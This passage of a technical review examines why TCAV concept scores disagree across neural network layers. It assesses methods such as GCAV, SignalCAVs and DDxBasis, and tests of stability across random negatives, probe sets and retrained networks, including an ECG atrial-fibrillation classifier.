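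They trained a network on each version and measured the cosine similarity between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was not positive in the first network and was slightly positive in the second. In the third, the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores for "striped triangles" across several layers, as expected from the class rule. In the second network, the small similarity was enough to produce the high score for "red". Testing more layers gives little protection against this error, because a link between red and triangles in the training data can affect CAVs at several layers.

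CAVs for concepts that exclude each other, such as "red" and "green", often had negative similarity. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network has learned that one colour rules out another, so that "red" also means "not green and not blue". The probe images may explain part of the negative similarity. The negative images contain all the colours, so each colour's CAV points roughly from the average colour toward one of them. If such vectors have equal length and sum to zero, their average similarity is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six, whatever the network has learned. This fits the weaker negative similarities Nicolson and colleagues found in the version with six colours.

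Similar associations appear in ImageNet, although less clearly. The CAV for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the example photographs for "hedge" show one beside a path or road, so its similarity to "sidewalk" may come from the probe set instead of the network.

### Spatial dependence

A CAV can also encode where a concept appears. It has one entry for each value in a convolutional layer's grid of activations. Nicolson and colleagues calculate the length of the vector formed by the CAV's entries at each grid position. Positions where this length is near zero contribute almost nothing to the sensitivity.

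They created Elements probe sets whose objects appeared only on the left or only on the right. For ImageNet, they greyed out either the middle or the edges of striped images. The resulting CAVs had their largest entries roughly where the concept was visible. With ordinary probe sets, the average over many CAVs was even across the grid, but each individual "striped" CAV weighted some positions more heavily than others, depending on its random negatives.

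To check whether location affects TCAV scores, Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes that depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the concepts "striped left" and "triangle left" had high scores, while "striped right" and "triangle right" often did not differ significantly from the null score, which is correct given the class rule. In the ImageNet network, some concepts also scored above or below the null score for the class "anemone fish" depending on whether the probe images showed the middle or the edges.

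Position can matter even in convolutional networks, although a convolution applies the same weights everywhere and many networks end by averaging over all positions. Nicolson explains that this happens because of smaller pooling steps inside the network and padding at the image borders. In a preliminary test on a vision transformer, scores also varied with location, but substantially less than in a ResNet-50.

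An apparent conflict between layers could have a similar cause. If the probe images show a concept mostly in the same part of the image, a layer that preserves position may give a different score from one that has largely discarded it.

### Measurement error or different aspects of a concept

Researchers disagree about how to interpret differences between layers. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) treats them as inconsistencies that make comparisons across layers unreliable, and combines the CAVs from several layers into a single vector. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that each layer represents a different component of the concept. If so, the scores measure different things, and combining them could hide a real difference.

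TCAV scores contain noise, and Schnoor and colleagues attribute part of it to the rule that counts each sensitivity as 0 or 1. The uneven spatial patterns of individual CAVs also suggest that the choice of negative examples affects them.

Noise of this kind does not easily explain the Elements results. If a concept had no influence at any of five layers, and each layer had an independent 1% chance of a falsely significant score, significant scores in both directions would occur about 0.05% of the time, or in fewer than one of 690 pairs on average. Nicolson and colleagues found 38 even splits. The calculation is optimistic, however, because a peculiarity of the shared positive images could shift every CAV at a layer in the same direction and make a wrong score look significant.

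To support their own interpretation, Nicolson and colleagues used DeepDream, which starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image to increase a chosen quantity, in this case the dot product of the activations with a CAV. For "car", the early layers produced box-like squares and the later ones produced recognisable sections of cars. These images suggest that CAVs from different layers encode different things, but they are weak evidence about TCAV scores. Early layers respond to small patches of an image, so their DeepDream images would probably look simpler for any concept, and DeepDream does not measure the effect on a class score.

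Ordinary CAVs have a lower consistency error than random ones, which would be expected whether they are noisy estimates of one concept or accurate estimates of related components. The optimised CAVs still had a non-zero error, so better estimation alone would not make the layers equivalent. Layers can also conflict without noise, as in the small constructed network discussed earlier, which gave scores of 0 and 1 even though the probe images were perfectly separated.

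The positive score for "cross" is wrong if it is noise. If it is accurate, the fourth layer's CAV must encode something that favours solid red squares, perhaps the straight edges that crosses and squares share, and the label "cross" is misleading. Fresh probe images would help distinguish these explanations, because the conflict between layers should disappear if it came from a peculiar sample and remain if it came from what the layers encode.

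## Methods designed to make scores agree across layers

GCAV and E-TCAV aim to reduce disagreement between layers. GCAV merges the CAVs from several layers and trains the result to give similar TCAV scores at all of them. E-TCAV computes each CAV as a difference of means and uses the score at the penultimate layer in place of the scores at the layers just before it. Both methods usually raise agreement, but this does not necessarily make the scores more accurate.

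### How GCAV combines layers

He and colleagues start from ordinary CAVs. For each concept they take 50 images from Broden and compare them with ten different sets of 50 random ImageNet photographs. Their Global Concept Activation Vector (GCAV) then takes four steps:

1. CAVs from different layers have different lengths, so nobody can average them directly. For each layer, a small network called an autoencoder learns to compress that layer's CAVs to a fixed length (4,096 numbers for two of the networks and 2,048 for the third) and to restore them afterwards.
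2. Another network adjusts the compressed CAVs. Its training rewards similarity between CAVs for the same concept at different layers, and dissimilarity from CAVs trained on random images. It also penalises large changes to any compressed CAV.
3. An attention module, which learns how much weight to give each layer, fuses the adjusted CAVs into a single vector, the GCAV.
4. The restoring half of each autoencoder, the decoder, converts the GCAV back into a CAV for its own layer. The usual TCAV procedure then gives a score at that layer.

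Training in the third step minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{var}}\,\mathrm{Var}(s_1, \dots, s_L) + \lambda_{\text{cons}}\big(1 - \cos(\tilde v_l, v_l)\big)$$

where $s_l$ is the TCAV score at layer $l$, $\tilde v_l$ is the decoded GCAV, and $v_l$ is the CAV decoded from that layer's own adjusted version. The second term is an average over layers. By default the variance term has three times the weight of the second term. Because a count of positive sensitivities has no useful gradient, training replaces it with a smooth curve that gradually steepens into a yes-or-no count.

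Despite the name, each layer's scores come from its own decoded vector rather than one global vector. Training does not require these vectors to have equivalent effects on the network, so the theorem of Nicolson and colleagues applies to them as it does to ordinary CAVs.

The scores $s_l$ also depend on a class, such as zebra. An ordinary CAV for "striped" depends only on the probe images and the layer, but a GCAV also depends on the zebra photographs and the gradients of the zebra score, because both enter the variance term. Training therefore adjusts the vector using the same quantity that the vector is supposed to measure.

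### Variance before and after

He et al. tested GCAV on three networks trained on ImageNet, with three classes (zebra, spider web and honeycomb) and three concepts per class. The standard deviation of the scores across layers fell in all 27 combinations of network, class and concept.

| Network | Average standard deviation, TCAV | Average standard deviation, GCAV | "Striped" for zebra, TCAV | "Striped" for zebra, GCAV |
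|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 0.168 | 0.053 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.096 | 0.045 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.108 | 0.034 | 0.145 | 0.017 |

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the variance for "striped" in GoogleNet fell by a factor of about 19. The reductions were smaller in two tests that used whole objects as concepts, from 0.176 to 0.098 for "car" and the class "cab", and from 0.132 to 0.102 for "bird" and the class "robin".

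He and colleagues also report a range ratio, which they define as the highest score minus the lowest, divided by the highest. This ratio cannot exceed 1 when the scores lie between 0 and 1, but the published values reach 1.576. They look more like the range divided by the mean, so the standard deviations are safer to use.

The paper also claims that GCAV suppresses concepts unrelated to the class, such as "dotted" and "zigzagged" for zebras. The GoogleNet results fit this claim, with mean scores of 0.699 for "striped", 0.503 for "zigzagged" and 0.373 for "dotted". In ResNet50V2, however, "striped" and "zigzagged" both score 0.597, and in MobileNetV2 "zigzagged" scores higher than "striped" (0.628 against 0.600). The scores in those two networks became steadier, but they don't separate "striped" from the supposedly irrelevant "zigzagged".

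### Lower variance as a training objective

GCAV's training minimises variance, so a fall in variance mainly shows that the training worked. The scores could be steadier because the new vectors capture the concept better, or because the training found vectors that happen to give similar counts at every layer, and the standard deviation would be the same in either case.

He and colleagues ran several variations that help to separate these explanations. The results below are for "striped" and the class "zebra" in GoogleNet.

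| Method | Mean score | Standard deviation across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.783 | 0.185 |
| GCAV, variance weighted 3:1 (default) | 0.699 | 0.042 |
| GCAV, variance weighted 1:1 | 0.841 | 0.172 |
| GCAV, variance weighted 1:3 | 0.820 | 0.192 |
| GCAV without the alignment step | 0.844 | 0.134 |
| GCAV without the fusion step | 0.672 | 0.220 |

With equal weights, almost all of the improvement disappears. With the weights reversed, the layers disagree slightly more than under ordinary TCAV. Removing the fusion step, where the variance penalty applies, also leaves more disagreement than before. Most of the stability therefore seems to come from the penalty rather than from a common concept that the alignment step uncovered. The mean score also ranges from 0.699 to 0.841 depending on the weight, a setting unrelated to zebras or stripes.

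When He and colleagues removed the consistency terms, the scores were about 0.5 at every layer. The layers then agreed almost perfectly, but the scores carried no information about the concept. They added the consistency terms to prevent this, and the default setting does keep the score for "striped" well above 0.5. But those terms only keep the new vectors close to vectors derived from the original CAVs, so they do not correct an original CAV that encoded the wrong thing.

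In a test that measured the change in scores rather than their variance, He and colleagues altered the probe images for "dotted" so that their activations at one GoogleNet layer resembled those for "striped". The ordinary score for zebras at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the GCAV score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. The smaller rise is an advantage if someone tampers with a single layer. Averaged over layers, however, the GCAV score rose from 0.37 to 0.53, which moved "dotted" from a negative to a slightly positive influence. The test covered one concept and one class.

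### Why a classifier's weights can miss the concept

*Navigating Neural Space* identifies a problem earlier in the procedure, in the classifier that produces the CAV. The classifier is trained to find the combination of activations that best separates the two sets of probe images, which can differ from the change in activations that the concept itself causes.

Suppose a layer has two activations. The brightness of a photograph adds the same amount $n$ to both, and stripes add 1 to the first. Photographs without stripes have activations $(n, n)$, and striped ones have $(n + 1, n)$. If brightness varies a lot, the first activation alone is not a reliable sign of stripes, because a high value could come from stripes or brightness. The first activation minus the second is always 1 with stripes and 0 without them, so a good classifier will use the weights (1, −1).

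Adding stripes, however, moves the activations along (1, 0). The −1 in the classifier's vector, (1, −1), only cancels the brightness. If the class score is $a_1 + 2a_2$, the sensitivity is 1 along (1, 0) and 1 − 2 = −1 along the classifier's vector. The TCAV score is therefore 1 with the concept's actual direction and 0 with the classifier's, even though the classifier makes no mistakes.

The alternative is to ask how the activations change with the concept label. *Navigating Neural Space* calls the result a pattern-based CAV, and *E-TCAV* calls it a SignalCAV:

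$$v_{\text{sig}} = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2\,|X|} \sum_{(a,\,t)} (a - \bar a)(t - \bar t)$$

Here $t$ is 1 for a positive probe image and 0 for a negative one, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of these labels, $|X|$ is the number of probe images, and the bars denote averages. If a share $p$ of the images is positive, the average of the products equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The variance $\sigma_t^2$ is also $p(1-p)$, so the two cancel and leave

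$$v_{\text{sig}} = \bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-}$$

In the example, brightness is on average the same in both groups and drops out of the difference, which leaves (1, 0).

The researchers tested this on images in which they could add or remove a concept. They put a timestamp on some skin-lesion photographs, brightened some hand X-rays, and generated cartoon birds whose species depends on a single body part. They then compared each CAV with the actual change in activations between images with and without the concept. In VGG16, an image classifier, the difference of means was closer to that change at all 13 convolutional layers on all three datasets, but the support vector machine (SVM), the classifier that most TCAV studies use, was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. High CAV accuracy therefore does not guarantee a good direction. The comparison somewhat favours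 the difference of means because the reference is itself a difference of activations, but that reference also matches what people usually mean by adding a concept.

The bird images can also be used to check TCAV scores, because a network can only recognise a species from its defining part. For that part, the researchers measured how far the score was from 0.5 in either direction. The difference of means reached the maximum distance in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but the classifier-based CAVs did not. In ResNet18, every kind of CAV reached the maximum. A score of 0 would also be at the maximum distance, even though it would wrongly mean that the defining part counts against the species.

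### When the difference of means goes wrong

The argument for SignalCAVs assumes that everything else in the images is unrelated to the concept label. Suppose instead that the striped photographs are on average 0.5 brighter. The difference of means is then (1.5, 0.5), which is partly a brightness vector. If the class score is $a_1 - 4a_2$, stripes alone raise it by 1, but the sensitivity along this vector is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The classifier's weights are still (1, −1) and give a sensitivity of +5, which has the right sign, so neither way of computing a CAV is always more reliable.

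This matters in medicine because clinical features tend to occur together. If photographs with irregular streaks also contain more hair, larger lesions or more rulers, the SignalCAV for streaks will reflect all of these features. Collecting more photographs of the same kind makes the vector more precise but doesn't remove their influence. The other features are also likely to affect the difference of means at every layer that encodes them, so scores can agree closely across layers while measuring a mixture of features.

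### Agreement with the penultimate layer

*E-TCAV* measures how closely scores at a network's last layers match the score at the penultimate layer. As explained earlier, the penultimate-layer score collapses to 0 or 1, so calculating it takes only one dot product per CAV and no class images. If scores at nearby layers agree with it, an analyst can use it for those layers too and skip the slower calculation. On photographs of faces, this shortcut reduced running time by 13 to 32%.

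The results below are layer agreement scores (one minus the difference between two layers' TCAV scores), averaged over concepts. The tests cover 28 concepts in 50 class-concept pairs, across five datasets: faces from CelebA, skin lesions from ISIC-2019, synthetic shapes, ImageNet photographs and Wikipedia comments. The image networks are ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, and the text network is RoBERTa.

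The results for the three image networks include 60 comparisons between an SVM and a SignalCAV, one for each combination of dataset, network and late layer. SignalCAV raised agreement in 41 of them, lowered it in 17 and left two unchanged. Agreement exceeded 0.75 in 45 comparisons with SignalCAV and in 35 with the SVM. These examples show the spread:

| Dataset | Network and layer | Agreement, SVM | Agreement, SignalCAV |
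|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | ResNet-50, layer4.2 | 0.762 | 1.000 |
| Skin lesions | ResNet-50, layer3.4 | 0.708 | 0.885 |
| Skin lesions | DenseNet-121, denselayer15 | 0.831 | 0.548 |
| Faces | Inception-v3, Mixed_7c | 0.420 | 1.000 |
| Faces | DenseNet-121, denselayer16 | 0.515 | 0.200 |
| Synthetic shapes | Inception-v3, Mixed_6e | 0.467 | 0.237 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, layer4.1 | 0.932 | 0.662 |
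| ImageNet | ResNet-50, layer3.4 | 0.443 | 0.244 |

The rise from 0.762 to 1.000 on skin lesions follows from algebra, although it looks like the clearest success. The only step between layer4.2 and the penultimate layer is an average over image positions, which is linear, and SignalCAVs from the same probe images always agree across a linear step. The same is true of Mixed_7c in Inception-v3. On the synthetic shapes, these two layers reach only 0.955 and 0.963, perhaps because the probe images differed between layers. The two layers account for eight of the 41 improvements, and those eight would have occurred whatever the networks had learned.

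The rise from 0.708 to 0.885 at layer3.4 is better evidence, because several non-linear steps lie between that layer and the penultimate one. For skin lesions overall, agreement improved in ten of the 13 comparisons whose outcome is not fixed by algebra. The SignalCAV scores also varied less when the negative images changed. In ResNet-50, the average standard deviation between runs on skin lesions fell from 0.268 to 0.111. *E-TCAV* explains that an SVM depends heavily on the few images closest to its boundary, whereas a mean depends on all the images.

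The failures are too large to be noise. An agreement of 0.200 means the scores at the two layers differ by 0.8 on average, so they are close to opposite. DenseNet's design may be one cause. Each layer adds a small group of new activations to those from earlier layers, so a CAV at one layer may capture only a small part of what the final step uses. That would not explain the ResNet-50 results on ImageNet, where agreement under SignalCAV drops from 1.000 at the last block to 0.662 one block earlier.

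The ImageNet test uses only one concept, "striped", and a handful of animal classes. *E-TCAV* suggests that the difference of means may give a poorer CAV when a network has to separate many classes, and recommends the SVM in such cases because it produces more agreement. Since agreement is then the criterion for choosing the method, high agreement is no longer independent evidence that the method was right.

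In RoBERTa, SignalCAV gave an agreement of 1.000 at all five layers tested, compared with 0.440 to 0.697 for the SVM. The network labels comments as toxic or not, and two of the three concepts are "insult" and "obscene". Agreement is easy to achieve when a concept is this close to the class, because a vector from ordinary tweets to insults probably points from non-toxic to toxic text in general, which is the distinction that the network learned.

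A test on faces has a similar weakness. SignalCAV gave "necktie" a score of 1.000 for the class "not blond" at all 15 layers tested. *E-TCAV* takes this as a sign that the CAV is correct, because about 99% of blond people in the dataset wear no necktie. But most people who wear neckties are men, so if blond men are rare in the photographs, a CAV that mainly encodes "man" would give the same score at every layer.

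### What the agreement score leaves out

Scores of 0.55 and 0.45 lie on opposite sides of a null score of 0.5 but have an agreement of 0.90. The layer consistency score of Nicolson and colleagues is therefore better for checking whether a concept counts for or against a diagnosis, while the agreement score is better for checking whether the number itself would change much.

Averaging over concepts can also hide a serious conflict. If seven concepts have identical scores at two layers and the eighth changes from 1 to 0, the average agreement is still 0.875. In a skin-lesion study, that eighth concept could be irregular streaks. To show that results do not depend on the layer, researchers should therefore publish every concept's score at every layer, along with the null scores.

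### Using every layer instead of choosing one

A different approach lets the layers disagree and adds up what each contributes. Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, build a classifier on top of DINOv3, a vision transformer that others trained on natural images and that they leave unchanged. At each of its 12 layers, 12 detectors divide the image into regions. Each detector produces a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly its pattern is present, and multiplies it by a fixed non-negative weight for each class. The score for class $k$ is the sum over all layers:

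$$\ell_k(x) = \sum_{u=1}^{144} g_u(x)\,W_{uk} + \sum_{l=1}^{12} b_k^{(l)}$$

where $g_u(x)$ is the value from detector $u$, $W_{uk}$ is its weight for class $k$, and $b_k^{(l)}$ is a constant for each layer. Every detector's contribution to a diagnosis is therefore known exactly. A further step groups the 144 detectors into four to six axes, each of which contrasts two groups of diagnoses, and the contributions of these axes and the constants still add up to the class score.

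The results suggest that differences between layers can be useful. On skin lesions, the best single layer reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis) of 80.0%, and the sum of all layers reached 86.1%. Layers at least four steps apart shared only 37% of their errors, and at least one layer gave the correct diagnosis for 95.9% of test images. A penalty that forced all layers toward the same answer could have removed part of this benefit. Because these layers give diagnoses rather than TCAV scores for a named concept, the results only indirectly support the view that CAVs at different layers represent different components of a concept.

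Huang and colleagues also tested whether their axes reveal a deliberate flaw. They drew a green dot on 90% of the melanoma images and 5% of the others, then trained the classifier on them. One end of a single axis carried 83% of the dot's evidence for melanoma. On test images where the dot appeared on other diagnoses instead of melanoma, removing that axis raised accuracy from 58.1% to 78.0%. This experiment is more informative than a comparison between layers because it shows how changing the model affects its diagnoses.

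DDxBasis can't replace TCAV for an existing product, because it explains only the classifier it trains. Its detectors learn their own patterns, and a separate model then proposes clinical names for the axes. The arithmetic is exact even if these names are wrong, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians have not yet checked the names in a blinded study. The axes are similar between training runs partly because the training objective includes a term that rewards similarity. With that term, the worst-matched axis had a correlation of at least 0.85 between runs. Without it, that correlation fell to 0.19, although the median axis still reached 0.84.

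*Concept Activation Regions*, by Crabbé and van der Schaar, represents a concept as a region of a layer's activations instead of a single direction. Striped animals may form several clusters, such as one for tigers and another for zebras, so that no flat boundary separates them from plain animals. The method draws a curved boundary around these clusters and scores a class by the share of its images that fall inside. In three datasets, this score correlated more strongly than TCAV's with the true share of class images that had the concept (0.86 to 1.00, compared with 0.52 to 0.74).

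The score contains no gradient, so like CAV accuracy, it measures whether the concept is present in the images, not whether the network uses it. The analyst still has to choose a layer. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that some versions of their method give identical results for two layers if the distances between all images are the same in both, but ordinary network layers stretch and compress those distances.

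### When agreement is evidence of correctness

Agreement between two measurements is useful evidence when they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each of two layers gives the correct direction of influence for 80% of concepts. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of concepts, and about 94% of those shared answers are correct. If they are wrong about the same concepts, they always agree, but only 80% of their answers are correct.

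Layers of one network are closer to the second case. They process the same probe images, and each layer receives its input from the one before. A link between two concepts in the training data, such as red and triangles in Elements, can therefore cause errors at several layers at once. Training for agreement makes these errors even more dependent. Agreement across layers is therefore weak evidence of correctness when the CAVs are computed separately, and almost no evidence when it comes from a variance penalty.

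Disagreement between layers is more informative than agreement. If "striped" counts for a class at one layer and against it at another, an analyst can't simply say that the network treats stripes as evidence for the class. GCAV removes this disagreement from the final scores, so anyone who uses it should also publish the original scores.

A better test would use a case where two layers disagree and the correct answer is known, such as the influence of "cross" on the class "solid red squares" in Elements. Only a negative influence fits the class rule, but GCAV could make the two layers agree on a score either above or below the null score, and the variance penalty would be equally low in both cases.

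## Studies that repeat the analysis with new samples and retrained networks

When two layers give different TCAV scores for the same concept, an analyst can learn more by repeating the analysis and changing one thing at a time.

| What changes | What stays the same | If the difference between layers disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The random negatives | Network and positive examples | It was probably sampling noise |
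| The whole probe set | Network | It depended on the example images |
| The network, retrained from another starting point | Architecture, training data and probe set | It belonged to one trained network, not to the architecture or the task |

The standard TCAV procedure only includes new negatives, so a difference that survives it may still come from the positive examples.

### New random negatives

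In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) kept an image classifier fixed and trained 50 CAVs for "tail", each with a different random seed. They then used each CAV to pick out cat photographs, and it found between 18% and 86% of them, depending on the seed. TCAV scores might not vary as much, because the study used random numbers instead of photographs as negative examples, and because finding images tests whether a concept can be decoded from the network, not whether the network's predictions are sensitive to it.

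Wenkmann and Garreau's result that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as $1/N$ applies to a common situation, in which an analyst has a few positive images and can draw as many random negatives as needed. For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

Here $\beta_N$ is the CAV computed from $N$ random images, and $\beta_\infty$ is the vector it converges to as $N$ grows. For large $N$, the error follows a normal distribution with covariance of about $\Sigma/N$, so using ten times as many random images cuts the variance to a tenth. The proof assumes that this limit exists and that the random images surround the average positive image in activation space. Because the limit depends on the positive images, adding more random images makes a CAV more precise but can't correct for poorly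 chosen positive images.

They tested this on four kinds of data:

- Photographs: ImageNet classifiers, with the textures "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" as concepts.
- Tables: a small network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, with "male" and "female" as concepts.
- Text: language models applied to film reviews, with positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts.
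- Images combined with text: two models that process both, with the same textures as concepts.

For each value of $N$ between 10 and 300, they trained 50 CAVs and measured how much they varied, then repeated the whole experiment ten times. CAV variance fell in all four settings, but the rate depended on how they computed the CAV. They fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$, and the curves for one ResNet-50 layer give these values:

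| Method | Variance at N = 10 | Variance at N = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| Linear SVM | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

An exact $1/N$ law would give a 30-fold reduction. The theorem describes very large $N$, and 300 images may be too few for it to apply. Adding negative examples in this range hardly helped SVMs, which most TCAV studies use. The result for the difference of means is consistent with the lower variance that *E-TCAV* found with SignalCAVs.

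The variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling while the CAV kept improving. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to class images with a true sensitivity near zero. For example, 60% of zebra photographs might have a clearly positive sensitivity to "striped", 20% a clearly negative one, and 20% a true sensitivity of zero. If the estimated sensitivities of the last group change sign together from one CAV to the next, the score switches between 0.6 and 0.8, however many negative examples the analyst uses.

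The fitted curves also show roughly how large a difference between layers can arise by chance. With 50 random images per CAV, the score from a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.05 at each of the two ResNet-50 layers. The difference between the layers then has a standard deviation of about 0.065, or 0.012 after averaging over 30 runs, so a gap of 0.5 could not plausibly come from the choice of random images. But for the two layers of a film-review classifier, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.2 in a single run, so an analyst who ran TCAV once per layer could easily mistake chance variation for a conflict between them.

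### How to spend a fixed computing budget

Suppose an analyst can afford $R$ random images and divides them into $s$ runs of $N = R/s$ images each. If the variance of one run's score is $a/N + b$, the variance of the average over all runs is

$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{a}{N} + b\right) = \frac{a}{R} + \frac{b}{s}$$

The first term is the same however the analyst divides the images into runs, and the second shrinks with more runs. With 2,000 images and the fitted values for one ResNet-50 layer ($a = 0.0396$, $b = 0.00134$), a single run of all the images gives a standard deviation of 0.037, while 40 runs of 50 images give 0.007. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many runs of modest size for a stable TCAV score. An analyst who needs a stable CAV, for example to edit a network's activations, should instead use the difference of means with as many images per run as possible. Wenkmann and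 Garreau add that the right numbers of images and runs depend on the layer and the architecture, so numbers that work for one network may be too small for another.

Averaging many small runs reduces variance, but it doesn't remove a bias that every run shares. In Schnoor and colleagues' formula, the expected score for an image is $\Phi(\sqrt{n}\,\mu/\sigma)$, which is closer to 0.5 when each CAV uses fewer images. Suppose every class image has a positive true sensitivity at two layers, but $\mu/\sigma$ is 0.2 at one layer and 0.05 at the other. With 50 images per CAV, the expected scores are 0.92 and 0.64. With 2,000, they are 1.00 and 0.99. Averaging hundreds of small runs would therefore give a very stable difference of 0.28 between the layers, even though the true sensitivity is positive for every image at both. Recalculating the scores with more images per CAV would reveal the bias, because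 the gap would narrow.

The positive examples need a similar check. When Wenkmann and Garreau varied their number, larger sets generally made the CAV more stable, but the effect on the TCAV score was less predictable. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, describe a test that splits a concept's images into two sets with no overlap, computes a CAV from each, and measures how similar the two vectors are as the sets grow. A similarity close to 1 shows that the CAV is repeatable, but not that it detects the concept. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) therefore multiplies the average similarity between repeated CAVs by a measure of how well they separate the concept from other concepts. A CAV with a separation of 0.9 and a similarity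 of 0.3 gets 0.27. Calculating this product at each layer can help identify layers where the CAV is too unstable for a comparison.

### A different probe set

Larger samples don't help if the images come from an unsuitable source. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), using a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. They computed CAVs for the same 32 concepts from each of two collections of probe images, ADE20k and Pascal.

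Both sets of CAVs could detect their concepts. Given a random image with the concept and a random one without it, the CAV ranked the first higher 92% of the time on average for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

The TCAV scores may have differed less than the CAVs did. The choice of collection may also explain only part of the difference, since two CAVs from separate halves of ADE20k might also have a low similarity. As a useful baseline for their own comparisons, Nicolson and colleagues measure how similar CAVs for one concept are across different sets of random negatives.

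Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that explanations differ between the two collections because the mix of images differs. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images, so a "dog" CAV has to separate dogs from different things in each. Other explanation methods had the same problem. One method, which assigns a concept to each unit in the network, gave 60 of 123 units very different labels depending on the collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data. This applies to negative examples too, because in a melanoma study, a CAV that separates streaks from everyday photographs may mostly detect skin.

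They also found that concepts can be harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. They measured this with average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks the correct images first, adjusted for how common each concept or class is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden and 37.5% for the scene classes. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five main concepts in one explanation of it scored between 9.6% ("screen door") and 39.9% ("toilet"). If a network detects bathrooms better than screen doors, it probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by first finding the screen door.

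The comparison is somewhat unfair because an entire network was trained to recognise the scenes, while each concept was detected by a linear classifier on top of a network trained for something else. A network could also use a concept that it detects imperfectly. Even so, a concept that is hard to detect is likely to have a poorly determined CAV, which makes its scores less trustworthy at any layer.

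### What later work on probe sets added

In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal with a scene classifier of the same design. They ranked the concepts by importance for each of 50 scene classes, scaled the ranks from 0 to 1, and measured how much each concept's scaled rank changed when they changed the probe set.

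| Method | Average change in rank |
|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.41 |
| Regression on human concept labels | 0.41 |
| U-ACE, the method they propose | 0.19 |

The regression predicts the network's class scores directly from people's labels of what each image contains, without using CAVs, yet its rankings changed as much as TCAV's. Some of the instability therefore comes from measuring concept importance on two different collections of images, and better CAVs would not remove it.

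The TCAV figure may be unreliable. Piratla and colleagues used the layer just before the class scores, where a single CAV gives a score of exactly 0 or 1, and they ordered concepts with equal scores alphabetically. Unless they averaged over many CAVs, much of the ranking could have been alphabetical.

U-ACE estimates how uncertain each concept's presence is and gives less weight to uncertain concepts, so a concept that is rare or missing in the probe set gets an importance near zero. This is sensible, but some of the added stability comes from assigning near-zero importance to concepts for which the images provide little evidence. The experiment covers only one layer, so it doesn't show whether a new probe set would change the differences between layers.

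### Retraining a network that detects atrial fibrillation

Two training runs on the same data can produce different networks, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, tested whether TCAV results hold when the network is retrained. Their network detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity.

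The study used 84 recordings, each about a day long, cut into ten-second windows. The network is small, with four main blocks of layers. On patients it had not seen in training, it ranked a random window with atrial fibrillation above a random one without it 97.6% of the time.

They tested three concepts defined from the database's annotations: irregular timing between heartbeats, the share of abnormal ("ectopic") beats, and distance to a change of rhythm. They tested each concept after the second, third and fourth blocks. For each of the nine combinations of concept and block, they trained 200 CAVs, each on a new sample of up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without it. Unlike the usual procedure, this varies the positive examples as well as the negatives. They compared the resulting scores with those of CAVs trained on random labels.

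Irregular timing is a defining feature of atrial fibrillation, so a CAV for irregular timing might simply separate windows with the diagnosis from windows without it. To prevent this, Jennah and colleagues retrained the CAVs only on windows without atrial fibrillation. Six of the nine results kept their direction and remained significant. At the final depth, irregular timing changed from a negative to a positive influence, and ectopic beats became significant. Distance to a rhythm change lost significance at the middle depth. The control does not remove other differences between patients or recordings.

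They then trained four more networks with different random seeds, kept the data split and all other settings the same, and repeated the controlled analysis. These are the results for irregular timing at the middle depth:

| Seed 42 (original network) | Seed 123 | Seed 7 | Seed 999 | Seed 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Positive | Positive | Positive, not significant |

Jennah and colleagues count this as a reversal. They report that three of the nine combinations replicated, two were inconclusive and four reversed. An analyst with only the original network would have had no warning, because its result was highly significant over 200 CAVs and had passed the control for the diagnosis label.

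Only two of the three replications they count meet their rule, which requires a significant result in the same direction in all five networks. These two are irregular timing and ectopic beats, both at the early depth. The third, distance to a rhythm change at the middle depth, was not significant in the original network.

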